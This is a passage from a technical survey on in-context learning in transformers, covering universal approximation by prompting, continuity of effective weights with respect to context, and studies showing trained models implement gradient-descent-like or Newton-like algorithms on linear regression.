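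The underlying idea is to store a table of answers in the prefix. Let the query $x$ and the stored points $c_1, c_2, \dots$ be vectors of length one, and suppose we want the model to compute a function $g$. Each prefix token gets a key based on $c_j$ and the value $g(c_j)$, so that its score is $x \cdot c_j / \sigma^2$ for some small number $\sigma$. For vectors of length one, $\lVert x - c_j \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,x \cdot c_j$, and therefore

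$$e^{x \cdot c_j/\sigma^2} = e^{1/\sigma^2}\, e^{-\lVert x - c_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2} .$$

The first factor is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax, leaving an average of the stored answers in which the points nearest to the query count most. Statisticians call this the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. The query's attention to itself interferes with this average, so the prefix's scores must be high enough to outweigh it.

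This is consistent with the limit on attention. The ratios between the query's own tokens still cannot change, but the construction does not need to change them, because the query attends to the table. The table can hold any answers, so with a fine enough table the head can closely approximate any continuous function.

The drawback is that the table can be very long. If the queries vary in two directions and each direction needs ten stored values, the table has 100 entries. With ten directions, it has ten billion. Functions with a simple structure may need far fewer entries, but this method does not exploit that. Petrov and colleagues remark, about an earlier construction of theirs, that anyone who already has a lookup table with the response to every input does not need a learning algorithm.

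That earlier construction needs only a short prompt because its weights are specially built. A single trainable vector determines the transformer's response to every possible one-token query. The vector lists the responses, and the weights are designed to read the right entry. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, the vector can select any of the ten billion possible tables of responses, whereas an ordinary one-token prompt can select only ten of them. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) likewise shows that much shorter prompts are enough if one replaces the nonlinear function in the first layer with a special one.

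*Ask, and it shall be given*, a paper on the Turing completeness of prompting, proves that there is a single finite transformer that can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. The prompt acts as a program. This result does not imply that a given language model can run such programs.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that special weights are not always necessary. They keep the weights of a one-layer attention network random and calculate a soft prompt that makes the network act as a Nadaraya–Watson estimator. The number of stored points needed for a given accuracy depends on the number of directions in which the queries vary, which can be much smaller than the number of entries in their vectors. The length of the prompt, the width of the network and the size of the prompt's vectors trade off against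 one another. Unlike a text prompt, a soft prompt can contain vectors much larger than those of any real word.

Their result also shows that universality does not depend on training. The objection to the token patch as an explanation of in-context learning therefore applies here too.

### Any weights or these weights

Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, his doctoral thesis, describes how he set out to prove a basic limit on prompting. He looked for two functions that no prompts could draw from the same transformer, failed to find any, and ended up proving the opposite. His definition of universality explains how both kinds of result can be true. An architecture is universal in his sense if

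$$\exists\,\theta \;\; \forall g \;\; \forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \exists P : \quad \lvert f_\theta(P, x) - g(x) \rvert \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for all } x .$$

In words, there is a set of weights $\theta$ with which the model can approximate every target function $g$ to within any permitted error $\varepsilon$, given a suitable prompt $P$. A smaller error requires a longer prompt but no change to the weights. Earlier work let the model grow instead, which Petrov considers less informative because the model can then memorise every possible function in advance.

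To replace a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a prompted one, we would need a prompt that works with GPT-3's own weights. The definition permits any weights, and Petrov constructs them by hand. His constructions also leave out several features of real models. They assume unlimited numerical precision, and the proof for transformers relies on arbitrarily large vectors, which normalisation would shrink. Petrov leaves open whether gradient descent can produce weights with this property, and whether language models trained on large amounts of internet text already have it.

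## When effective weights can vary continuously with the prompt

According to the continuity claim, we can choose effective weights that change only slightly when the context changes slightly. A context determines a function from queries to the model's outputs, and the effective weights must reproduce that function. Under mild conditions, softmax attention makes the function vary continuously with the context. Choosing weights that vary continuously with the function is harder, because very different weights can compute nearly the same function.

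### What counts as a small change

The claim that effective weights can vary continuously with the prompt needs a notion of distance in which contexts can be arbitrarily close together. Words are discrete, and none lies halfway between "dog" and "cat". If we treated prompts as separate items too, no prompt would have others arbitrarily close to it, so every rule for assigning weights to prompts would be continuous, even a random one.

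One option is to measure distances between embeddings. A context of $n$ tokens is then a list of $n$ vectors, and a soft prompt can move gradually from the vector for "dog" to the vector for "cat". This distance compares contexts position by position, so it is undefined for contexts of different lengths, and moving the first word to the end can make it large even if the meaning hardly changes.

Another option ignores the order of the tokens. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2024), in *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners*, treat a context as a probability distribution that gives each of its $n$ token vectors a share of $1/n$. They compare two contexts by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work here is the share moved times the distance it travels. If tokens are single numbers, the contexts (0, 1) and (0.1, 1) are 0.05 apart,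 because half of the distribution moves by 0.1. The distance can also compare contexts of different lengths. For example, (0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are about 0.17 apart. *Transformers through the lens of support-preserving maps between measures* (2025) says this distance generalises an order-free distance between token sequences.

Ignoring word order is a serious defect for language, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be at distance zero. Furuya and colleagues therefore give each token an extra coordinate between 0 and 1 for its position. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) does the same but compares only tokens at the same position. It sets the distance to infinity if two contexts occupy different sets of positions, so adding a token is never a small change.

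We could also call two contexts close if the model answers every query almost identically after either of them. A good paraphrase would then be close to the original even if the two had no words in common. This definition makes the function vary continuously with the context, so only the choice of weights remains in question. For a fixed set of queries, we can measure the distance between contexts by the largest difference in output probabilities. This measure is less suitable for a layer's effect on the context's own tokens, because different contexts supply different inputs. For such cases, *Continuous transformations of probability measures and their transport representations* (2026) uses the Transport–Lebesgue distance, which pairs each input with its output and takes the Wasserstein distance between the two collections of pairs.

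### How smoothly attention varies

Softmax attention consists of products, exponentials and a division by a sum that is always positive. All of these are continuous, as are the usual MLPs, so the next-token probabilities vary continuously with the vectors of a soft prompt of fixed length. Normalisation could cause a jump, because it divides by a number that may be zero, but programmers usually add a small constant to prevent this. Choosing the most probable token does cause jumps, so the continuity claim should concern probabilities. If "yes" falls from 50.1% to 49.9% and "no" rises by the same amount, the answer flips although the probabilities have barely changed.

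Continuity sets no limit on how fast a function may change. A function is Lipschitz if there is a number $K$ such that

$$\lVert f(u) - f(v)\rVert \le K\, \lVert u - v \rVert \quad \text{for all inputs } u, v .$$

The function $x^2$ is continuous everywhere but not Lipschitz, because it becomes steeper without limit as $x$ grows. On the interval from $-R$ to $R$ it is Lipschitz with $K = 2R$. Attention behaves similarly. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention is not Lipschitz if its input vectors may be arbitrarily long, and proposes a variant, L2 self-attention, that is Lipschitz even then.

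In most transformers, normalisation limits the length of attention's input vectors to some number $R$, which depends only on trained weights. For masked attention with one head and $n$ tokens, Castin and colleagues proved that

$$K \le \sqrt{3}\, \lVert W_V \rVert \sqrt{\lVert A \rVert^2 R^4 (n+1) + n}, \qquad A = \frac{W_K^{\top} W_Q}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

Here $\lVert W_V \rVert$ is the largest factor by which $W_V$ can lengthen a vector, and $\lVert A \rVert$ is defined the same way for $A$. The bound grows with the square root of the context length. If $\lVert W_V \rVert$, $\lVert A \rVert$ and $R$ all equal 1, it is about 25 for 100 tokens and 245 for 10,000.

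Castin and colleagues then measured how steeply attention layers respond to small changes in their inputs, using text of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset. In BERT and a randomly initialised GPT-2, the steepness grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, so doubling the text increased it by about 19%. With inputs constructed from one token vector and many copies of another, it grew as $\sqrt{n}$, or about 41% per doubling. In the trained GPT-2, it could grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$, apparently because the lengths of the token vectors were correlated with the length of the text. This is consistent with the theorem, whose bound also depends on $R$.

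Another bound in the same paper does not depend on the number of tokens, but it contains the factor $e^{2\lVert A \rVert R^2}$. From the values that Castin and colleagues report for trained BERT and GPT-2, the exponent is at least about 200, so the factor exceeds $10^{86}$. Bounds for a whole model are also loose. If each of GPT-3's 96 layers could enlarge a difference by up to 20%, multiplying the factors would allow the difference to grow about 40 million times, though the layers would rarely all enlarge the same difference by the maximum. We can be confident that the function is continuous, but we cannot use these bounds to determine whether changing one word will have a small effect.

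Furuya and colleagues prove something close to the converse. For any continuous rule that takes a context and a query token to an output, and any desired accuracy, a single transformer can approximate the rule to that accuracy for contexts of any length. If the tokens have $d$ entries and the output has $d'$, the transformer needs at most $d + 3d'$ entries per vector and $d'$ heads per layer, however small the permitted error. The proof does not limit the number of MLP weights and leaves out normalisation. Since a continuous rule can be arbitrarily steep, the architecture alone does not guarantee gradual changes.

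For masked attention the theorem needs further conditions, because a token suddenly becomes visible when it moves from just after the query's position to just before it. One condition limits how fast the tokens may change from one position to the next. Any finite text meets this condition if the limit is high enough, but neighbouring words can be completely different, so the limit has to rise in proportion to the number of tokens. A fixed limit therefore covers ordinary texts only up to a certain length.

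### Routing among experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the output can jump even when the context changes gradually. Suppose a router sends each token to the expert with the higher score, and for some query the two experts would return 3 and 5. If a gradual change in context raises the second expert's score above the first's, the output jumps from 3 to 5. The jump is smaller if the router keeps several experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by their gate values. For example, replacing an expert with a gate value of 0.2 with another whose output differs by 2 changes the total by 0.4.

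The effective weights can vary continuously even when the output jumps in this way. Suppose the context raises one expert's score by $c$ for every query. Adding $c$ to that expert's bias in the router has the same effect without the context, and this weight change varies continuously with $c$ even though the answers to individual queries jump. In a model without hard routing, the output is a continuous function of the weights, so it can jump only if the weights jump too.

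The patches that Goldwaser and colleagues construct for these models can also jump because they change only the active experts. When a new expert replaces an old one, the correction moves from the old expert's weights to the new one's. Keeping a suitable correction in the inactive experts too could avoid this without affecting the current output.

### From a function back to its weights

Even when the function varies continuously, the weights may be unable to follow it. Consider a network with one hidden unit and two weights,

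$$f(x) = a \tanh(bx),$$

and suppose that changing the context moves a number $t$ from $-1$ to $1$. For each $t$, the prompted model computes

$$g_t(x) = \begin{cases} t \tanh(2x) & \text{if } t < 0, \\ t \tanh(x) & \text{if } t \ge 0 . \end{cases}$$

These functions join continuously at $t = 0$, where both formulas give zero for every $x$. The outputs at $t = 0.001$ and $t = -0.001$ differ by at most 0.002. For every $t$, some weights reproduce $g_t$ for all queries, so the all-queries claim is exactly true.

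We can work out the weights from the function. For large $x$ the output approaches $a$ or $-a$, so $a$ must equal $t$ in size. The slope at $x = 0$ is $ab$, which has to be $t$ for positive $t$ and $2t$ for negative $t$. The size of $b$ is therefore 1 for every positive $t$ and 2 for every negative $t$. At $t = 0$ we may choose any $b$ if $a = 0$, but whichever we choose, the size of $b$ jumps from 2 to 1 as $t$ increases through 0. The continuity claim is therefore false here, even though the context changes the function smoothly.

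The trouble comes from $a = 0$, where changing $b$ has no effect on the output. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, studies models with such singular parameters, mainly to understand how they affect learning from data. They also matter for continuity. With $a = 0.001$, moving $b$ from 1 to 2 changes the output by at most 0.0003. Conversely, a change of 0.0003 in the function may require a change of 1 in a weight. Similarly, when a hidden unit in an MLP has outgoing weights close to zero, its incoming weights hardly matter. If one context gradually switched off one use of a unit and the next switched on another, the situation in the example would arise.

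Allowing a small error removes the jump. The functions $\tanh(2x)$ and $\tanh(x)$ differ by at most 0.30, so for small $t$ it matters little which one we use. If we accept an error of 0.01, we can keep $a = t$ and move $b$ steadily from 2 to 1 as $t$ goes from $-0.033$ to $0.033$. The weights are then continuous, but $b$ changes about 15 times as fast as $t$. The continuity claim should therefore state both the permitted error and how fast the weights may change.

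A larger network removes the jump without any error. With two hidden units, we can write the function as

$$a_1 \tanh(x) + a_2 \tanh(2x),$$

setting $a_1 = t$ and $a_2 = 0$ for positive $t$, and $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = t$ for negative $t$. Both weights are continuous.

This trick works much more generally. Consider all soft prompts of a fixed length whose vectors stay within a bounded region, and suppose their functions vary continuously over the queries of interest. Then we can choose a finite list of sample contexts so that every permitted context is close to one on the list. We place a network for each sample context side by side and mix their outputs in proportions that vary continuously with the actual context. Only the proportions have to change, so the effective weights are continuous, and we can make the error as small as we like. But the result is a lookup table that may be enormously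 larger than the original model. If the network may grow without limit, an approximate continuity claim is almost trivial, much like the per-query claim. It is informative only when the effective weights have to fit the original architecture.

Symmetries can cause a different kind of failure. Let $w$ be a vector with two entries, and consider a network with two ReLU units that computes

$$\varphi(w \cdot x) + \varphi(-w \cdot x) = \lvert w \cdot x \rvert .$$

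If $w$ turns through half a circle, it becomes $-w$, so the two hidden units swap weights and the function stays the same. Suppose the context is a single vector that can point in any direction, and $w$ turns half as fast as this vector. One full turn of the context then restores the original function but leaves the weights swapped. We can follow the weights continuously during the turn, but we cannot assign one set of weights to every context without a jump somewhere on the circle. In a sensible version of the continuity claim, weights that differ only in the order of the hidden units would count as equal.

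### Where the patch formulas jump

A jump in one formula does not refute the continuity claim, but researchers do use particular formulas, and their continuity is easier to check.

The token patch for an attention output $a$ that the context shifts by $\delta$ has the norm

$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert = \frac{\lVert W\delta \rVert}{\lVert a \rVert} .$$

The patch is continuous as long as $a$ is not zero, and it grows as $1/\lVert a \rVert$ when $a$ approaches zero. Suppose the required correction $W\delta$ is $(0, 1)$. For $a = (0.01, 0)$, the patch contains an entry of 100, and for $a = (-0.01, 0)$ the same entry is $-100$. A different solution would not avoid this growth, because any matrix that turns a vector of length 0.01 into one of length 1 has a norm of at least 100.

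For a fixed query, this cannot happen in the first block if we remove the whole context. There $a$ is the attention output for the query alone, which does not depend on the context, so the patch is proportional to $\delta$. In later blocks the query's vector already depends on the context, so $a$ can too. Dherin and colleagues therefore require a non-zero $a$ in every block. Their alternative method, which removes context tokens one at a time, is more fragile because each step divides by the length of a different attention output. For a context of 100 tokens, 100 such lengths in each block must stay away from zero.

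If the MLP has a bias $b_1$, adding $W\delta$ to it makes the same correction without any division, and this change is continuous whenever $\delta$ is. Many recent models have no such bias, but RMSNorm fixes the length of the MLP's input apart from trained scales, so the patch no longer divides by a small number. If the vector is very short before normalisation, a slight change may still reverse its direction, and normalisation then enlarges the difference. For example, $(0.01, 0)$ and $(-0.01, 0)$ become roughly $(1.41, 0)$ and $(-1.41, 0)$.

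The change to Gemma's scale vector can also jump, because it is found by dividing by the normalised value. In the earlier example, where an entry has to rise by 0.5, the change of scale goes from 500 to $-500$ when the normalised value moves from 0.001 to $-0.001$. Goldwaser and colleagues replace a divisor of exactly zero with 1 to avoid an error in the program. The change of scale is then 0.5, but it has no effect on the output because the scale multiplies zero.

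Their more stable procedure, which mainly changes the MLP's last matrix, can also make the weights jump. Suppose the output has two entries with scales 2 and 1, and the target is $(1.5, 0.001)$. The normalised vector that comes closest to the target after scaling is about $(1, 1)$. If the target moves to $(1.5, -0.001)$, the closest is about $(1, -1)$, so the patch to the last matrix changes abruptly although the target has moved by only 0.002. The scale vector corrects the remaining error in both cases, so the output is still exact. The procedure reduces rounding errors, as its 16-bit results showed, but does not make the weights vary continuously.

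### Continuity through a penalty

A static patch fitted by least squares is unstable when the sample queries are nearly alike. Suppose two queries have attention outputs $(1, 0)$ and $(1, \varepsilon)$ and need corrections of 1 and 2. For a single output number, the patch is one row, and the only exact solution is $(1,\ 1/\varepsilon)$, whose second entry grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0. Mazzawi and colleagues use a ridge penalty, which adds $\rho$ times the sum of the patch's squared entries to the error. The solution has the same form as before, except that $Z = \sum_i a_i a_i^{\top}$ becomes $Z + \rho I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Since $Z$ has no negative eigenvalues, $Z + \rho I$ is invertible for any positive $\rho$, and its inverse varies continuously with $Z$.

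| $\varepsilon$ | Patch without a penalty | Patch with $\rho = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (1, 100) | (1.49, 0.50) |
| 0 | no unique solution | (1.49, 0) |
| −0.01 | (1, −100) | (1.49, −0.50) |

The penalty makes the patch continuous but less accurate. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, both queries receive a correction of about 1.5, although one needs 1 and the other needs 2. A smaller penalty would fit them better but let the patch change faster.

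Mazzawi and colleagues repeat their layer-by-layer fit over batches of sample texts. For models with biases, each step is continuous if the sample texts, the penalty and the number of steps are fixed in advance, so the final weights vary continuously with the prompt's embeddings. Two of their choices can still make the weights jump. In the arithmetic tests, they picked the best of ten fitting steps, and a small change to the prompt could change which step was best. Their sample texts also include the answers, so a prompt change that alters an answer replaces some of the tokens in the sample.

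It is easy to find a patch that varies continuously with the context if it doesn't have to be accurate, since a patch of zero for every context is continuous. The question is how small the error on new queries can be when the patch varies continuously.

### Adding more examples

In the comparison mentioned earlier, Dherin and colleagues measured the difference between each token patch and the next. As the context grew, this difference shrank smoothly towards zero with attention but stayed large and irregular with a recurrent layer. They suggest that this explains why standard recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning.

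The Wasserstein distance extends the earlier argument about averages to unequal attention shares. Adding one token to a context of $n$ tokens moves a share of only $1/(n+1)$ of the distribution, over a distance of at most $D$, the largest distance between two tokens. If the patch is Lipschitz in this distance with constant $K$, it changes by at most

$$\frac{K D}{n+1} .$$

An attention layer without positions depends on the context only through this distribution, so a bound of this kind is natural.

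A recurrent layer has no such property because it updates a state as each token arrives. Suppose the new state is half the old state plus half the new token. If the tokens alternate between 1 and $-1$, the state eventually alternates between $1/3$ and $-1/3$, changing by $2/3$ at every step however long the context becomes, while the average of the tokens settles at zero. Yet for any fixed number of tokens, the state is a continuous function of them, and changing one token by 0.01 never changes the state by more than 0.005. The recurrent layer's irregular patches therefore show that recent tokens keep a strong influence and are compatible with continuity.

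Shrinking steps also do not guarantee that the patch settles. Steps of $1/2$, $1/3$, $1/4$ and so on shrink to zero, but their sum grows without limit. In Dherin and colleagues' comparison, every example in a context came from the same function, which favours a stable average. If a context of 100 zeros continued with 100 ones, the average of its tokens would drift from 0 to 0.5, though no single token would move it by more than 0.01.

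### Steep changes and jumps

A few more examples can sharply change a model's behaviour, and in the garbled-word test a single example was enough to change GPT-3's. Adding the first example to a short instruction is a large change of context under any of the distances above, so a sharp change in behaviour is not evidence of a discontinuity.

A sharp change can also come from a steady change of weights. Suppose that after $k$ examples a model follows a new rule with probability

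$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,5 - 0.5k}} .$$

This probability is 0.7% with no examples, 50% with ten and 99.3% with twenty. Most of the rise happens between the sixth and the fourteenth example, so the switch would look fairly sudden on a graph. But a single bias that rises by 0.5 with each example reproduces the whole curve. If each example counted ten times as much, with the same starting probability, the switch would take only two examples, and the bias would still rise in equal steps.

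The scoring method can make the change look even sharper. If the model always gives its most probable answer, its behaviour flips when $p$ passes 50%. Counting a 20-token answer as correct only if every token is right has a similar effect. Raising the chance that each token is right from 90% to 99% raises accuracy from 12% to the 82% calculated earlier. In the tanh example, by contrast, a weight jumped while the behaviour hardly changed. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a graph of behaviour against the number of examples whether the effective weights change continuously.

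We need smaller steps to tell a steep change from a jump. The function $\tanh(1000x)$ and the function that switches from $-1$ to $1$ at zero look the same when sampled at intervals of 0.01. At intervals of 0.0001, the first never changes by more than about 0.1 between neighbouring points, while the second still jumps by 2. We cannot keep reducing the step with ordinary text, because the nearest alternative to a word is a fixed distance away. Soft prompts allow much smaller steps, down to the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

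## Gradient descent in transformers trained on regression

The training claim is that the effective weights are close to those that training on the context would produce. Its best support comes from small transformers trained on regression problems like those in the earlier numerical checks. Each context lists pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ from a new hidden linear function, and the model has to predict $y$ for a new input $x$. Squared error is the obvious loss for such problems, so researchers don't have to devise one afterwards to make the updates look like training.

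### A gradient step inside attention

One layer of linear attention can compute the prediction that a linear model would make after a gradient step, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). Consider a linear model that predicts $wx$, with initial weight $w_0$. One step of size $s$ on the squared error of all the pairs gives

$$w_1 = w_0 + s\sum_i (y_i - w_0 x_i)\,x_i ,$$

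and the prediction for a new input becomes

$$w_1 x = w_0 x + s\sum_i (y_i - w_0 x_i)\,(x_i x) .$$

The last sum has the form of linear attention. For each pair, the key is $x_i$ and the value is the error $y_i - w_0 x_i$. The query is $x$. In the construction, one token holds both numbers of a pair. The key and query matrices pick out the first number, the value matrix computes the error, and the output matrix multiplies the result by $s$.

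Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the initial weight is 0 and the step size is 0.2. The errors are 2 and 4, so the weight rises by $0.2 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 2$, and the prediction for $x = 3$ is 6. In the attention layer, the scores are 3 and 6 and the values are 2 and 4, so the output is $0.2 \times (3 \times 2 + 6 \times 4) = 6$. (Von Oswald and colleagues give the values the opposite sign and reverse it at the end.)

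A single step reaches the correct weight only because a step size of 0.2 happens to suit these inputs. With the pairs (2, 4) and (3, 6), which come from the same function, the same step size would raise the weight to 5.2 and the prediction for $x = 3$ to 15.6. A trained layer's step size is fixed, so it can only be one that works well on average.

More layers allow more steps. The first layer updates the prediction for the query and also subtracts the new prediction for each context example from its target, which leaves the remaining errors for the second layer. With a step size of 0.1, the first layer raises the weight to 1 and reduces the targets from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. The second layer then adds $0.1 \times (1 \times 1 + 2 \times 2) = 0.5$, so the weight is 1.5, the same as after two ordinary gradient steps.

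This weight belongs to a linear model that the attention layer simulates, not to the transformer itself. It is a sum of value-key products, so it is the same for every query. Fine-tuning the transformer on the two pairs would instead change its key, query and value matrices. The construction therefore supports the training claim for the simulated model, but not for the transformer that contains it.

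### What a trained layer computes

A construction shows what a layer could do with suitable weights, but training may find different weights. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear-attention layer on randomly generated problems, each with ten pairs and inputs of ten numbers. They compared it with the constructed layer, using the step size that gave the lowest average loss. On 10,000 new problems, the two layers had the same loss and made nearly identical predictions. The linear models they simulated, which can be recovered by measuring how the predictions respond to small changes in the query, also agreed almost perfectly.

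The researchers also tested unusual cases, since two methods can agree on typical problems and differ on others. When inputs came from a wider range than in training, both layers lost accuracy to the same extent. When the researchers applied the trained layer 50 times in a row, multiplying each update by 0.75, the loss fell just as it did with repeated gradient descent.

They also averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, after correcting for a difference in scale that does not affect the output. The averaged layer performed equally well. Averaging two sets of weights that compute the same function can produce a different function, as the earlier ReLU example showed, so this result is good evidence that training had found the construction itself.

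The match with gradient descent was weaker when the models used standard transformer components. A single softmax head could not perform as well as a gradient step, but two heads came closer. For small scores, $e^{s_{ij}}$ is approximately $1 + s_{ij}$, and the second head can subtract the unwanted constant. Normalising the vectors before attention also made the results worse.

Ordinary text does not put an input and its answer in the same token. When von Oswald and colleagues put $x_i$ and $y_i in separate tokens, a two-layer model performed as well as one gradient step rather than two. The first layer apparently copied each answer next to its input, which left only the second layer for the gradient step. This model took about ten times as long to train, and training succeeded only with a softmax in the first layer.

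### Which algorithm a deeper model matches

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained softmax transformers with up to 16 layers on similar problems with 40 pairs. They compared the models' predictions with those of several standard methods, including nearest neighbours, one gradient step and ordinary least squares, which finds the weights with the smallest total squared error. With inputs of eight numbers, the 16-layer model's predictions were closest to those of least squares, with a squared difference below 0.01. When the context has fewer than eight pairs, many weight vectors fit them perfectly. The least-squares solution is the shortest of these, and the model's predictions agreed with it.

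When the researchers added noise to the answers, the model matched ridge regression, which penalises large weights. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a penalty of 1 gives a weight of $10/(5+1) \approx 1.67$ instead of 2. The penalty that best matched the model grew with the noise, and it always gave the lowest expected error for that noise level and spread of hidden weights.

The closest match also depended on depth. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not close in absolute terms. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, even without noise, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

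Gradient descent from zero eventually reaches the same weights as least squares, so we can't tell how a model finds its answer just because the answer agrees with least squares. Suppose the only pair has the input $(1, 1)$ and the answer 2. The weights $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$ all fit, but every gradient step from zero is a multiple of $(1, 1)$, so it ends at $(1, 1)$, the shortest solution.

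Akyürek and colleagues trained probes, small networks that predict a quantity from another model's activations. On problems with four-number inputs, the probes could recover $\sum_i y_i x_i$ starting around layer 7 and the least-squares weights starting around layer 12. Most methods for solving the problem would compute these quantities in that order. However, this shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it, and Akyürek and colleagues call their probing results preliminary.

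### Faster than plain gradient descent

Plain gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The step size has to be small enough for the direction with the most variation, so the weights change slowly in directions with little variation. Preconditioned gradient descent avoids this by using a different step size for each direction.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, studied a single linear-attention layer mathematically. They proved that one preconditioned step minimises the training loss. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$ and the context has $n$ pairs, the best step size for that direction is

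$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k} .$$

For two directions with variances of 100 and 1, the step sizes are about 0.009 and 0.16 with 20 pairs, and about 0.010 and 0.91 with 1,000 pairs. With unlimited pairs, they would be 0.01 and 1, and a single step would reach the correct weights. The steps are smaller with fewer pairs because a small sample gives a less reliable gradient. These step sizes come from the distribution of training problems and stay the same for every context.

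Proving that a minimum exists does not show that training reaches it. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that training by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, does produce a transformer that learns linear models in context. For deeper models, Ahn and colleagues proved only that several steps of preconditioned gradient descent correspond to a critical point, a set of weights where the gradient of the training loss is zero. Such a point need not be a minimum, but in their experiments with three layers, training led to weights with the predicted structure, and the loss at these critical points was close to zero.

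In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. The models matched a variant called GD++, which also multiplies the input vectors in each layer by $I - \gamma XX^{\top}$, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs in the context. If $XX^{\top}$ has the eigenvalues 8 and 1, a transformation with $\gamma = 0.08$ changes them to about 1.04 and 0.85. The inputs then vary by similar amounts in the two directions, so a single step size suits both.

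Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deeper softmax models use something faster still. Least squares requires the inverse of a matrix $S$, the sum of the products $x_i x_i^{\top}$. Newton's method finds it by repeating

$$M' = 2M - MSM .$$

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), $S$ is the number 5, and the weight is $M$ times 10. Starting from $M = 0.1$, the method compares as follows with gradient descent with a step size of 0.1:

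| Step | Weight with gradient descent | Weight with Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 5 | 1.9375 | 1.99997 |

Gradient descent halves the error at every step, while Newton's method squares the relative error.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems with 20-number inputs and up to 40 input-output pairs. To see how the prediction develops across layers, they froze the model and trained a separate output layer on each layer's activations. From the third layer to the ninth, each layer improved the prediction about as much as three Newton iterations. Some layers improved it as much as hundreds of gradient steps.

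They then made half the directions vary 100 times as much as the others, and chose new directions for every problem so that no fixed preconditioner could help. The model did about as well as 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. This is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but weaker evidence for Newton's method. Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method, meaning one that also uses the curvature of the loss. They note that other researchers later found a variant of gradient descent with similar speed. The prediction that a separately trained output layer extracts from each layer may also differ from what the next layer uses.

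The same study included an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, which made much larger errors and fitted recent pairs better than early ones. This agrees with the irregular token patches that Dherin and colleagues measured for a recurrent layer, where recent tokens keep a strong influence.

Transformers can in principle use second-order methods for harder problems. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) constructs weights that let a transformer do this for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The proof does not show that training finds such weights.

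Even for linear regression, the algorithm depends on the model's depth, the noise and the distribution of training problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, draws the same conclusion about the training distribution. "Gradient descent" is an accurate name for what a single linear-attention layer learns, but it is too narrow for deeper models.

### Token patches as gradient steps

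Dherin and colleagues look for gradient descent in the transformer's own MLP weights. Let $a_i$ be the query token's attention output when the context consists of its first $i$ tokens, and let $W_i$ be the patched matrix that reproduces their effect. The next token then changes the matrix by

$$W_{i+1} - W_i = \frac{W_0\,(a_{i+1} - a_i)\,a_0^{\top}}{\lVert a_0 \rVert^2} .$$

They call this sequence the implicit learning dynamics of the context and write each change as a gradient step.

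One can write any sequence of matrices as gradient descent by choosing a suitable linear loss for each step, as Dherin and colleagues acknowledge in a remark. They think the interesting part is the form of the update, which measures how much each token changes the attention output. But a token that makes the answer worse also causes an update, so the form alone is not evidence of learning.

They also give a special case in which the loss is the squared error on the pairs. It uses linear attention with hand-chosen weights, and the MLP is a single row, $(w_0, -1)$. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), $w_0 = 0$, a step size of 0.2 and the query $x = 3$, the context moves the attention output from $(3, 0)$ to $(0, -6)$. Multiplying by the row $(0, -1)$ gives the prediction 6. The token patch is $(2, 0)$, so the patched row is $(2, -1)$. The patch thus puts the result of the gradient step, 2, into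 one of the transformer's weight matrices.

Even here, the tokens do not act as successive training steps. The model computes both errors with the initial weight, so the first pair raises the weight to 0.4 and the second adds 1.6, for a total of 2. In ordinary training on one pair at a time, the second step would start from 0.4 and end at 1.68. Dherin and colleagues therefore describe the total as a single gradient step on the whole context.

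If each input has several numbers, the token patches differ from query to query. As in the earlier linear-attention example, though, a single change works for every query, and here that change is the full gradient step. In this special case, the training claim and the all-queries claim are both true of the transformer's own weights.

Dherin and colleagues compared the token patches with actual fine-tuning in a one-block transformer with softmax attention, trained on regression with two-number inputs. They fine-tuned its first MLP matrix on the pairs in the context, one at a time, and computed the token patch for each context length. The test loss fell similarly under both methods, and the two kinds of weight change pointed in similar directions.

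The similar loss curves are weak evidence, because two exact pairs usually determine a linear function of two numbers, so any successful method would improve quickly. The similar directions are more informative. Fine-tuning uses a loss chosen in advance, and rewriting the patches as gradient steps cannot make them align with the gradients of that loss.

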